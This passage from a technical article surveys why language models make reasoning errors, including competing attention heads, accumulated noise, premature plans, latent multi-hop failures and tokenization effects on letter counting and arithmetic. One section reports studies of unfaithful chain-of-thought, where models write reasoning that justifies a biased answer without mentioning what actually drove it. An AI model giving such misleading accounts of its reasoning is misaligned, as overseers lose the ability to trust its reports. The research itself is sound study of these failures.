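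These count as execution slips because R1's plan of listing each point's links and following them would have worked. The invented links are harder to classify, since some may be misreadings and others may result from an earlier omission that left the model with no real path to the goal. The counts come from one model on networks chosen to be very hard, so they describe how R1 fails near the limit of its ability rather than how often it fails.

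When a model looks up the wrong value, it usually returns one that appeared in its context. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports tests of 54 models in which the same key took several values in turn, and the model had to retrieve one of them. Values that had never appeared accounted for only 0.9% of the 5,409 errors in which later values interfered with an earlier one, and 0.2% of the 9,753 errors in which earlier values interfered with a later one. The models therefore mostly confused the order of real values, as in state staleness, where a step uses a value that has since changed. R1's invented links are consistent with this, because a false link can join two points that both appear in the prompt.

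Training can reduce slips, but the size of the improvement is easy to misread. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models a network of yes-or-no variables, with the probabilities that connect them, and asked for the probability of one variable. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers in the right format. In the traces, they found that some wrong answers came from copying the wrong probability out of the prompt or from mistakes in addition and multiplication. More often, the derivation was wrong, for example because the model treated two connected variables as independent.

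Both kinds of error became less common with training. For one type of question, the share of 80 traces with a derivation error fell from 40% to 16% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80% to 41% in the 3-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model had also largely stopped showing its work, with the share of its traces containing no explicit summing of probabilities rising from 36% to 80%. Writing fewer steps left it fewer places to make a visible mistake, and it still answered most questions wrongly. Another model, o4-mini, labelled the errors, and one of the researchers checked 30 of its judgements on derivation errors and agreed with 25.

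### Reliable and unreliable components

All these counts come from reading the models' output, which shows that a model slipped but not why. Two research groups examined the network's internals at the moment of a slip, and both found that the right answer was present but outweighed by a wrong one.

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied a simple skill, closing parentheses in a line of code. A prompt might end in "print(str(str(123", which needs three closing parentheses. They tested seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The models' tokenizers have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model has to choose the right one in a single prediction. All seven models were perfect when the answer was one or two, but most did badly at three and four, and GPT-2 XL had 0% accuracy on both.

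Rai and colleagues studied what each attention head and MLP neuron contributed by applying the logit lens to its output. They measured how often each one scored the correct token above the other three. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head in layer 30 was right almost 100% of the time across all four tasks, while the complete model averaged 96%. Such heads are rare. Of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, 38 reached 70% accuracy on just one task, three on two tasks and one on three.

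Most of the other useful components were right only in narrow circumstances, and they often raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. A neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama shows why. It adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. When one parenthesis is needed, that number is negative (−1.04 on average), which favours the single-parenthesis token. When four are needed, it is positive (1.29), which favours the four-parenthesis token but unavoidably favours the three-parenthesis one too. Rai and colleagues conclude that errors occur when many such components outweigh the few reliable ones.

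Their repair, RASteer, amplifies the reliable components. It ranks attention heads by the number of tasks they do well, and then by a score that combines how often they promote the right token with how seldom they promote a wrong one. It multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2 before they enter the residual stream. Amplifying the top 10 heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on three and four parentheses. Amplifying the top 60 raised every model to about 100% on every task, except that GPT-2 Small still failed on four parentheses.

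Amplifying a few heads did little harm on other tasks. Rai and colleagues amplified the top 20 heads in three of the larger models and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Llama2-7b improved from 11.6% to 17.1%, Pythia-6.9b improved slightly, and CodeLlama fell from 30.5% to 29.9%. RASteer can strengthen only signals that the model already computes, and its results on simple arithmetic were mixed. Pythia's multiplication accuracy rose from 14.4% to 34.7%, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% in addition and subtraction. Llama3-8b, which was already fairly accurate, gained 6 points in multiplication and at most 2 in the other operations.

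The experiment shows that a stronger signal from the reliable heads is enough to produce the right token, but not that there was a faulty mechanism to overcome. The result would be the same if those heads were simply too weak. Switching off the unreliable components would test the explanation more directly. A successful repair may also reveal little about where the fault is. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100%, so neither set can be the one place where the error began. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic prompts, which differ only in a number, may exaggerate the benefits.

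### Heads that favour the wrong token

In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) switched off the competing components in the middle of written chains of reasoning. They used seven tasks that can be made longer without requiring a new skill, such as multiplying numbers with more digits, counting more objects, or tracking a state with two possible values through a longer list of people's actions. Accuracy fell as they added steps, which they call hops, but the errors were unevenly spread over the chain. In the state-tracking task with 50 hops, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name. Other types of error hardly became more common as the task grew.

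This concentration let Li and colleagues examine a few exact positions. They compared predictions at positions where the model had written the wrong token with those at similar positions where it had written the right one. Using the logit lens, they found attention heads in the later layers that write the answer into the residual stream. Six of the ten most important heads were the same for right and wrong predictions. When the model made a mistake, two of these heads still ranked the correct token highly, about fourth on average, while the token the model wrote ranked second or third.

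The difference therefore had to come from earlier in the network. Li and colleagues set one attention head at a time to zero at every position and measured how the output probabilities changed. Some heads were essential for any sensible prediction. Among the rest, the heads that supported right predictions hardly overlapped with those that supported wrong ones. Switching off any one of four heads in the second group raised the average probability of the correct token by about 0.6. They then repeated the test on fresh samples of 100 wrong and 300 right predictions from each of two tasks. Switching off single heads corrected many of the wrong predictions and left the right ones mostly intact. After the correction, the model relied on almost the same heads (93.3% of the top 15) as when it had been right from the start.

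This is stronger evidence of competition than amplification can provide, because removing one contributor lets the correct signal prevail without being amplified. It also makes the error harder to label. Recalling the wrong name at hop 40 looks like an execution slip, but three of the four heads are in the first layer, where the model is still relating tokens to their neighbours. A change there would have prevented the error, so by definition it could have a mechanical origin. Li and colleagues did not test whether these heads take part in detokenization. The heads may instead copy local patterns from the text, which the researchers suggest as one explanation for the heads' effect.

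Test-time correction of reasoning (TCR) turns the finding into a repair that works while the model is writing. It needs to know when to intervene and which head to switch off. For the timing, it uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probabilities are spread over different tokens, which tends to be higher where these errors occur. When the entropy exceeds a fixed threshold, a small trained model looks at the text so far and picks three heads from a list of eight to ten. TCR switches off each of the three separately and lets the resulting predictions vote on the token. Li and colleagues also tested a version that is told exactly where the errors are. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks:

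| Model | Unaltered | TCR | TCR told where the errors are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-Instruct | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, knowing the exact positions would add almost 13 points to what TCR achieves, which means much of the difficulty is noticing the error in time. The results in the last column can't be achieved in real use because they require knowing the right answers, and even they don't approach 100%. LLaMA3-8B remained at 0% in long multiplication even with the positions supplied, which suggests that the model may have had no correct signal to release on this task.

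The choice of head matters. Li and colleagues tested whether part of the benefit came simply from making the model choose a different token by banning the original token and sampling again. This helped only slightly on the state-tracking task and did substantial harm on two others. It is less clear how well the method works on new tasks, because five of the seven tasks also supplied training examples for the small model that picks the heads. On the other two, Qwen2.5-7B gained 4 and 5 points. In tests on errors from these two tasks, the small model's pick was effective 53% of the time, compared with 80% on the tasks it had trained on.

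### Small errors that add up

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a different explanation that doesn't involve rival heads. In their view, attention is always slightly inaccurate, and the inaccuracies add up over a long task until the model produces a wrong token. Their account covers repetitive tasks with a single correct output, where every token comes from a small set such as the ten digits.

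They start by imagining an ideal version of the model that does the task perfectly. The real model's parameters differ slightly, so its final vector at each output token misses the ideal one by some distance. If the distance is below a threshold τ, the correct token still wins. To get the whole output right, the model must therefore keep its largest miss below τ. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the largest miss can point in q directions, which correspond roughly to the plausible wrong tokens. In each direction, they take it to be normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of σc, where c is the length of the task and σ is a constant. The miss grows in proportion to length because similar tokens tend to produce similar errors, which reinforce one another instead of cancelling out. The chance of a completely correct output is then

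accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2), with r = qσ²/τ²

Here Γ is the gamma function, an integral that runs from zero to infinity, and γ is the same integral stopped at the value after the comma, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. The formula has two adjustable parameters. One is q, and the other is r, which stands for the rate of noise. With q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The consequences are easiest to see next to a simpler theory, in which every step has the same independent chance p of going wrong and accuracy is (1 − p)ᶜ. In the following illustration, r is 0.0001 and p is about 0.46%, values chosen so that the two curves agree at 100 steps:

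| Length of task | Accumulating noise | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

As noise accumulates, accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops steeply. The model works the same way at 200 steps as at 50, but someone who tested it at both lengths might think it had lost the ability to do the task. In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this kind of drop as a collapse of reasoning, on puzzles that included the Tower of Hanoi. Raju and Netrapalli offer their formula as an alternative explanation.

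Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results closely, while a formula that assumed independent slips did not fit them well. Two of the tasks were reversing a list and repeatedly multiplying and adding to a starting number, with a different pair of small numbers at each step. The new formula matched all three models on both, except that it predicted higher accuracy than Flash achieved on short lists. Some other results deviated from it systematically, and in one case it failed completely. Raju and Netrapalli attributed that failure to additional effects, and the formula worked again when they changed the problem to make those effects insignificant. They also used their analysis to write prompts that improved accuracy significantly, according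 to the lay summary of *A model of errors in transformers*.

The close fit is limited evidence, because two parameters, fitted separately for each model and task, leave considerable freedom to match a curve that falls from near 100% towards 0. A version in which the errors partly cancel, so that they grow with the square root of the length, fits about as well. Raju and Netrapalli prefer their own version because its values of q are small enough to interpret as a handful of rival tokens. They worked only from outputs, and nobody has measured the supposed noise in these models' attention.

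The findings of Rameshkumar and colleagues give some independent support to the view that long tasks fail through accumulated slips. Some of the networks they tested were simple chains, in which every point leads to exactly one other. Models did much better on these than on branching networks, but their accuracy still dropped quickly when the chains became long enough. When the links were listed in the order of travel, accuracy was nearly perfect. Rameshkumar and colleagues regard the drop as a limit on reasoning, partly because the reasoning models rarely ran out of room to write. But a chain requires no choice of route, and the order of the list affects how hard it is to find the next link, which suggests that the difficulty lies in lookup.

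The accumulated noise and competing heads accounts are partly compatible. In both, a few wrong tokens compete with the right one and become more likely to be chosen as the task gets longer. The accounts differ on what should repair the error. If the fault is spread thinly across the attention mechanism, removing one head should rarely help, yet Li and colleagues found single heads whose removal often restored the right token. They studied models of about 8 billion parameters, while Raju and Netrapalli studied much larger ones, so both could be right about their own models. Fitting the formula to an open-weight model with and without TCR could connect the accounts. If r fell with TCR, the harmful heads would be a source of the noise.

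### Plans that are wrong before the first step

Neither account explains a chain in which each step is correct but they are the wrong steps to take. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) traced such errors to the model's state before it had written anything. They trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Each problem defines several quantities in terms of one another, in random order, and asks for one of them. Suppose that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y. The shortest solution calculates X and then Y, and leaves out E. All arithmetic was modulo 23 (the remainder after division by 23), which kept the numbers small and calculation errors rare.

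The models solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and almost never calculated anything unnecessary. To do this, a model must work out in advance which quantities it needs. Ye and colleagues looked for this information with probes. They appended the name of a quantity to the question and trained a linear classifier on the last layer to predict whether the solution required that quantity. They also allowed a small adjustment to the input embeddings, because the added name changed the input. As a control, they trained the same probe on a model with random weights, where the probe did much worse.

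The next test used problems with the same facts but a new question, which led the models to calculate more unnecessary quantities. In one set of these problems, the probe was right for 93.4% of all quantities. But it was right for only 105 (31.6%) of the 332 unnecessary quantities that the models went on to calculate. For the other two-thirds, the model's activations already marked the quantity as necessary before the first step. In a harder set, this share was about four-fifths. The pattern hardly changed when the model generated its solutions by comparing four candidate continuations, so unlucky token choices do not explain it.

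These solutions were correct but had wasted steps. When the answer was wrong, the model had usually tried to calculate a quantity before it had the values it needed. Ye and colleagues probed the model's activations at the end of each sentence of the solution to see which quantities they marked as both needed and ready to calculate. The probe was 99.2% accurate over all quantities in one set of problems, but only 52.2% accurate for the first wrong quantity in a failed solution. In about half of these failures, the activations already pointed to the wrong next step when the model began the sentence. This does not mean that the error was present before the whole chain began, and the other half of the failures may have arisen as the model wrote.

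Ye and colleagues did not test whether altering these activations would change the plan. They are cautious about applying the results to large commercial models, though they observed GPT-4 and GPT-4o making similar mistakes. Their experiments also suggest that planning depends on the number of layers. A model with 16 narrow layers solved longer problems than one with 4 wide layers and twice as many parameters, though both wrote out their steps. Writing out steps helps with the calculations, but the model still has to choose the next calculation in a single pass through its layers.

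In larger models, a bad plan may mean that the model has no suitable method. Lu, Zhao and colleagues asked models counterfactual questions, such as how likely an outcome would have been if one variable had been different. The standard approach is to build a second copy of the network for the imagined case. In the traces the researchers read, no model of any size tried this, before or after training, and describing the approach in the prompt made little difference. A method can also be valid but so laborious that slips become likely. Some models summed over all the variables at once, which produces long products of probabilities, while others eliminated one or two variables at a time. Reinforcement learning moved the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models towards the step-by-step method, possibly because the long sums had often ended in mistakes. Those mistakes are still slips, but a better plan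 would have prevented many of them.

### Answers settled before the chain

In Ye and colleagues' problems, the model prepared its plan in advance but still needed the chain to find the answer. Sometimes the answer is also decided before the chain begins. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reordered the choices in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always A. This biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards A on the new question. The models then wrote reasoning that justified the biased answer without mentioning the pattern. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 reasoning tasks.

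A reader could probably find a faulty step in one of these chains, perhaps a fact given too much weight or a forgotten exception. Under the definition used here, that step is the origin only if changing it would have prevented the wrong answer. If the model was going to choose A whatever it wrote, correcting the step doesn't change the answer, because the model may produce another bad reason or still answer A despite the good one. Reordering the examples does prevent the wrong answer, so the origin is in how the model processed the prompt, and the faulty step is a symptom even though it appears before the answer.

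In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model's answers depend on its written steps. They cut chains short or inserted a mistake, let the model continue, and checked whether its answer changed. The results varied greatly by task, and on some tasks the written steps had little effect on the answer. So a wrong step that comes before a wrong answer did not necessarily cause it.

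The danger is probably greatest when the model could have guessed an answer without any working, as with multiple-choice questions, and smaller in long calculations. Cheng and colleagues measured a large gain on word problems, which would have been impossible if the models had usually chosen the answer before writing the chain. R1's omitted links are also plausible origins of the failure, because its later steps followed from them. Confirming this would still require restoring the link and letting the model continue from that point.

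### Two lookups in a single pass

Some questions require several steps of reasoning, which a model must carry out within its layers if it answers immediately. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", it must identify John Lennon and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) found that models identify the intermediate person in the early layers and begin the second lookup only afterwards, in later layers. Those later layers may no longer contain the fact that the second lookup needs, so a model can fail to combine two facts even when it has learned both.

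They tested this by back-patching. They took an activation from a later layer, where the model had already identified the intermediate person, inserted it at an earlier layer, and ran the rest of the network again, so that the second lookup could use the layers it had missed. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, at least one patch produced the right answer. That figure is an upper limit on what the method could repair, because it counts a question as repaired if any combination of layers worked. A practical system would have to choose the combination without knowing the answer.

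This failure is more common for some kinds of fact than others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested questions for which the models could recall each fact separately and the two ends of the chain were unlikely to have appeared together in the training data. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the unwritten intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. A shortage of layers alone would not explain such a large difference, so how a model stores or retrieves each kind of fact must matter too.

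The same thing can happen inside a written chain when one line combines two lookups without stating the result of the first. If step 6 names the wrong spouse because the model never wrote down the performer, the error looks like a slip of recall. Asking directly for John Lennon's spouse would show whether the model can retrieve that fact. If it can, the repair is to have it write the performer's name first, so that the second lookup starts from a token in the input and can use every layer.

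## Testing the input side by changing the input

If a model goes wrong because its early layers misread the prompt, the same question in a different encoding may get the right answer. Re-encoding is therefore a natural first test for a mechanical error. It is also cheap, since some versions need only a new prompt. The tester keeps the task fixed, changes how the text reaches the network, and runs the model again. There are four common changes, listed here roughly in order of how much they can establish:

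| Change | Example | Access required | What an improvement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space out the characters | "r a s p b e r r y" | Any chat interface | Separate letters help, or the extra spaces do |
| Regroup the digits | 8,302,080 for 8302080 | Any chat interface | The usual grouping of digits gets in the way |
| Supply other tokens for the same text | "raspberry" as nine one-letter tokens | Control over token numbers, which usually means open weights | The division into tokens affects the answer |
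| Insert a correct transcription into the working | The response opens with the letters in order | Control over the start of the response | The model can finish the task once it has the letters |

Adding spaces or commas changes the text as well as its tokens, so an improvement could come from either change. Encoding the same text with different tokens avoids this problem. If the prompt lists the word's letters and the model still fails, reading the word was not its only difficulty.

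### Letters inside tokens

Counting letters in a word is the usual example of a task that tokenization makes hard. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", and people often conclude that the model cannot count the r's because its input does not represent letters individually.

Boman shows that this doesn't follow. If the tokens z₁ to zₙ spell out a word when joined together, the number of times a letter a occurs in the word is the sum of its occurrences in the pieces:

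#ₐ(word) = #ₐ(z₁) + #ₐ(z₂) + … + #ₐ(zₙ)

Adding the number of r's in each token of "strawberry" gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the number of r's in every token and add the relevant counts, without representing the letters at separate positions. This proves only that the method is possible. A trained model may not have learned that "berry" contains two r's, or may have learned this but fail to add the counts.

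Boman turns these possibilities into three hypotheses:

- **Representation:** accuracy changes when the model receives the same word and instruction in a different valid division into tokens.
- **Counting load:** accuracy falls as words get longer or repeat the letter more often, even when the number of tokens and the familiarity of the word stay the same.
- **Trace:** accuracy rises when the working already contains the correct letters in order, and falls when someone corrupts that list.

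All three could be true of the same model. Only the first is directly about tokenization, and much of the early evidence is relevant to the second.

### Length and repeated letters

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o made a mistake on 17% of the words, and most of the other models failed on more than half. Fu and colleagues then calculated how strongly errors went together with various properties of the word, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

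| Property | Correlation with errors, lowest to highest of the eight models |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the word | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Average frequency of its tokens | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of letters minus number of different letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

The models counted letters in rare words almost as accurately as in common ones, but they were much less accurate when a letter was repeated. When a letter occurred two or three times, most wrong answers were too low. The models seldom reported letters that were not in the word, so they apparently encoded which letters it contained but not how many of each.

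Part of the effect of length comes from the scoring. A word counted as wrong if any letter's count was wrong, so longer words gave more chances for a mistake. Fu and colleagues also compared letters that occur twice within one token with letters that occur once in each of two tokens. The error rates were similar, which they took as evidence that tokenization is not the main problem. But in both cases the letters were inside larger tokens. The comparison shows that crossing a token boundary matters little, but it does not test whether the model would do better if every letter had its own token.

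In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) asked about one letter at a time, which removes the scoring problem. Seven models averaged 77% on counting, from 62% for Llama-3.3-70B to 89% for GPT-4o. Accuracy again fell as the true count rose (average correlation −0.31) and as words got longer (−0.21), but it hardly varied with the number of tokens (−0.05). The models were much worse at finding a letter's position, averaging 44% for its first occurrence and 32% for its last, and they did worse when the letter was inside a longer token. Tokenization may therefore obscure letters' positions more than their counts.

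### How more recent models count

By 2026, letter-counting results depended heavily on whether the model wrote the letters down. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) is mainly about how shopping agents respond to persuasion, but it includes a letter-counting test of six commercial models. The researchers asked about "raspberry" and three invented words, such as "waspbewwy", and included one question about a letter that was absent. Each model answered each of the five questions 100 times with its reasoning setting off and 100 times with it on. The researchers also checked how often the models spelled out the word in their visible answers.

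| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Answers that spell out the word, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With reasoning off, the Claude models usually spelled out the word and made no errors, so turning reasoning on could not improve their accuracy. The GPT models answered in one short sentence and gained much more from reasoning. Spelling out the word more often did not always mean higher accuracy, since Flash Lite did so far more often than GPT-5.4 but was slightly less accurate. Still, a tester who compared the models with reasoning off would be comparing some that had written out the letters with others that had not.

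The single-word results show why a famous example makes a poor test. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 gave the correct number of r's in "raspberry" 95 times out of 100 and the correct number of w's in "waspbewwy" 0 times out of 100. It may have learned the answer for "raspberry", or for the much-discussed "strawberry", without being able to count. But 100 repetitions of a question test only one word, and five questions are too few to estimate accuracy on words in general.

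Small open-weight models do much worse if they have to answer immediately. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,000 questions whose answers were equally often 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same answer, usually 1. Always answering 1 would score fairly well on ordinary words, because most letters in them occur only once.

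Even this failure may not begin at the input. Datta and colleagues used probes and found information about the correct count in the early and middle layers, and their patching experiments suggest that a few components in the last layers then suppress it. If so, changing the encoding could help by strengthening a signal that was already there, so an improvement would not prove that the letters had been missing.

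The probe results need some caution, because a probe can predict a count without detecting any counting. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in its first set of test words. Only a fairly long word can contain the same letter three times, so word length partly predicted the count. After the researchers corrected for length, two other clues remained. The letter in the question predicted the count 46% of the time, partly because about half of the questions with the answer 3 asked about "e". The number of repeated letters predicted it 59% of the time. The researchers then used only words with exactly two repeated letters and balanced the letters they asked about. Each clue now did no better than always choosing the most common count, which was right 27% of the time. Datta and colleagues also chose their probe words by count, so word length may have helped their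 probes too.

### Grouping digits from the right

Numbers give a clearer example of an error that depends on tokenization. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divide a long number into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. People group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, used commas to make the models group digits from the right, and tested them on adding numbers of seven to nine digits. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

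GPT-3.5's errors point to the cause. Both groupings worked about equally well when the answer was as long as one of the numbers being added, but accuracy with the usual grouping fell to 8.25% when the answer was longer than both. In nearly all of these failures, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference, so ordinary arithmetic difficulty does not explain the failures.

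One of their examples shows what happens to the groups:

- From the left: 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36
- From the right: 8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536

With grouping from the right, each group in the answer depends on the two groups above it and perhaps a carry. With grouping from the left, the first groups sum to 1,182, or 1,183 with the carry. The answer's first token holds only 118, so the 3 starts the next token. That 3 is the fourth digit, which GPT-3.5 kept getting wrong. Singh and Strouse suspect that this misalignment causes the errors, though they did not look inside the model.

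Singh and Strouse also tested whether the improvement came from the familiarity of commas in written numbers or from the extra computation that each added token gives the model. Unusual separators, as in 8#302#080, worked nearly as well as commas. To test the effect of extra tokens, they put separators between groups counted from the left, which added just as many tokens to the prompt, and separately added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change recovered the lost accuracy. Separators in the wrong places often made the results worse, and the model sometimes "corrected" the number by adding zeros at the end.

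The same test can show whether the model can repair the encoding on its own. When GPT-3.5 restated the problem with commas before solving it, accuracy was almost as high as when the prompt contained the commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. The model could evidently convert between the groupings, but only did so when it wrote the numbers out again.

These results come from models released in 2023, and even among these the effect was weaker in a later version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. A tester also needs to know how the model's tokenizer splits numbers. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists PaLM, early Llama models and Qwen among those that give each digit its own token. Commas cannot change how such a model groups digits, so if they change its accuracy, the cause must be the punctuation itself or the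 added length.

### The same text in different tokens

A tester who can send token numbers directly can change how text is divided into tokens without adding commas or spaces. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) the same text in non-canonical tokenizations, valid divisions that the tokenizer itself would not produce. For example, " cat" is normally one token, but a space, "c" and "at" decode to the same characters. They divided the text either randomly into smaller pieces or into one token per character, and tested the models on 20 sets of questions.

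The models kept most of their usual performance. With random divisions, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4%, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. With one token per character, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. Since models rarely encounter such divisions in training, this is strong evidence against blaming every odd answer on tokenization. A model that assembles a word poorly can often still answer correctly, perhaps because the rest of the sentence provides enough information.

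But the averages hide some large losses. On the word problems of GSM8K, OLMo's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 38.1% when the input was split into one token per character, while Qwen's fell from 87.3% to 78.8%. Based on these three models, Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models are generally more robust. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) disputes this as a general rule. It reports large differences between languages, models and tasks, and treats robustness as a separate property that depends partly on how finely a tokenizer divides each language.

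The unusual tokens improved accuracy on some tasks. Llama-3.1-8B groups digits from the left, as GPT-3.5 does, and regrouping them from the right raised its accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. This confirms Singh and Strouse's effect in a different model and without added commas. On letter counting, using one token per letter raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%. In Boman's terms, the stage sensitivity is about 0.34 for arithmetic and 0.07 for letter counting.

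The second figure is surprisingly low if hidden letters are the main obstacle. Even with a token for every letter, Llama miscounted in more than a quarter of the words. The unfamiliar tokens may have lowered its accuracy somewhat while the visible letters raised it, so 0.07 is not a pure measure of the harm that ordinary tokens do. Still, the result fits the findings on repeated letters, which suggest that much of the difficulty is in the counting itself.

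Zheng and colleagues found that Llama could repeat an oddly divided word correctly about 92% of the time, but when asked to choose between that word and a real misspelling, it was right only 55.8% of the time, close to chance. The model apparently treats the unusual tokens as a typing error. The version of Llama without instruction tuning also recognized the words but often answered in misspelled nonsense, perhaps because it was continuing what it treated as badly spelled text. A failure after re-encoding may therefore come from the model's reaction to an apparent typo, so an improvement is more informative than a decline.

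### Putting the letters into the working

The last test gives the model a correct transcription and asks it to continue. Boman compares a direct answer with four kinds of working: the model's own, a correct one, one with a small error, and an irrelevant one of the same length. For the r's in "raspberry", the inserted versions might be:

- **Correct:** r, a, s, p, b, e, r, r, y
- **Corrupted:** r, a, s, p, b, e, r, t, y
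- **Irrelevant:** nine dots, separated by commas

If the model answers 2 directly, 3 with the correct list and still 2 with the dots, it can count the letters once it has them, so the likely fault is in getting from the word to its letters. If the corrupted list then changes the answer back to 2, the model is using the list. If the answer stays at 3, the model may be ignoring the list and recalling an answer. If the model gets the answer wrong even with the correct list, the difficulty is in counting or in using the list.

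The tester has to write the start of the model's response. That is simple with an open-weight model, but hosted models don't always allow it, and the reasoning they return may be only a summary. Putting the letters in the prompt is the nearest substitute, although the model might treat information from the user differently from its own working.

A transcription must not contain the answer. If the list reads "r (1), a, s, p, b, e, r (2), r (3), y", the model can copy the final 3 without counting. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) guards against this kind of copying by removing the numbers from the working before the model completes it.

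The irrelevant version is necessary because extra tokens can help even if they mean nothing. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler such as dots or the alphabet, placed between the question and the answer, raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%. Filler before the question did not help. A tester who inserted a correct derivation and saw the same gain might credit the derivation. However, *Think Fast* (2026) found practically no benefit from up to 1,000 filler tokens in other models and tasks, while repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models. Since a transcription also repeats part of the question, a further control could repeat the word without spelling it.

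A model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reproduces a response in which DeepSeek-R1 spelled "strawberry" correctly and began counting, then wrote "But I thought strawberry has two Rs". Its first guess was competing with the spelling it had just written. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes another failure, in which the model repeated the letters during long reasoning and answered 6 or 8 because it counted the r's across the reasoning instead of in the word. Spelling the word again would not fix either failure, because the letters were already available.

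### When spacing gives a misleading result

Spacing out a word is the easiest test to run, but its result is also the easiest to misread. Suppose a model miscounts the w's in "waspbewwy" but gets "w a s p b e w w y" right. The spacing may have given the early layers clearer information about the letters. But the user has also done the spelling, which was part of the original task, and the string no longer resembles a word whose answer the model might try to recall. The new format may also prompt the model to go through the letters one at a time, in which case the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

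Uzan and Pinter similarly object that inserted separators add noise, make the input longer and produce text unlike what the model saw in training. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that adding only spaces, line breaks or punctuation could raise accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 12 percentage points. A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tried several ways of altering words to expose their letters, and none helped every model. That could mean that tokenization was not the problem, or that the alterations created new problems.

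Each word should appear in every version of the test, because words differ so much in difficulty that comparing spaced words with a different set of normal ones could mislead. The set should include nonce strings (invented words like "waspbewwy"), with lengths and correct counts balanced, so that a model can't appear to count when it is relying on memory or habitually answering 1. The tester should also record the token numbers for each version. "Waspbewwy" is less familiar than "raspberry" and is probably divided into tokens differently, and without that record nobody can tell which difference affected the result.

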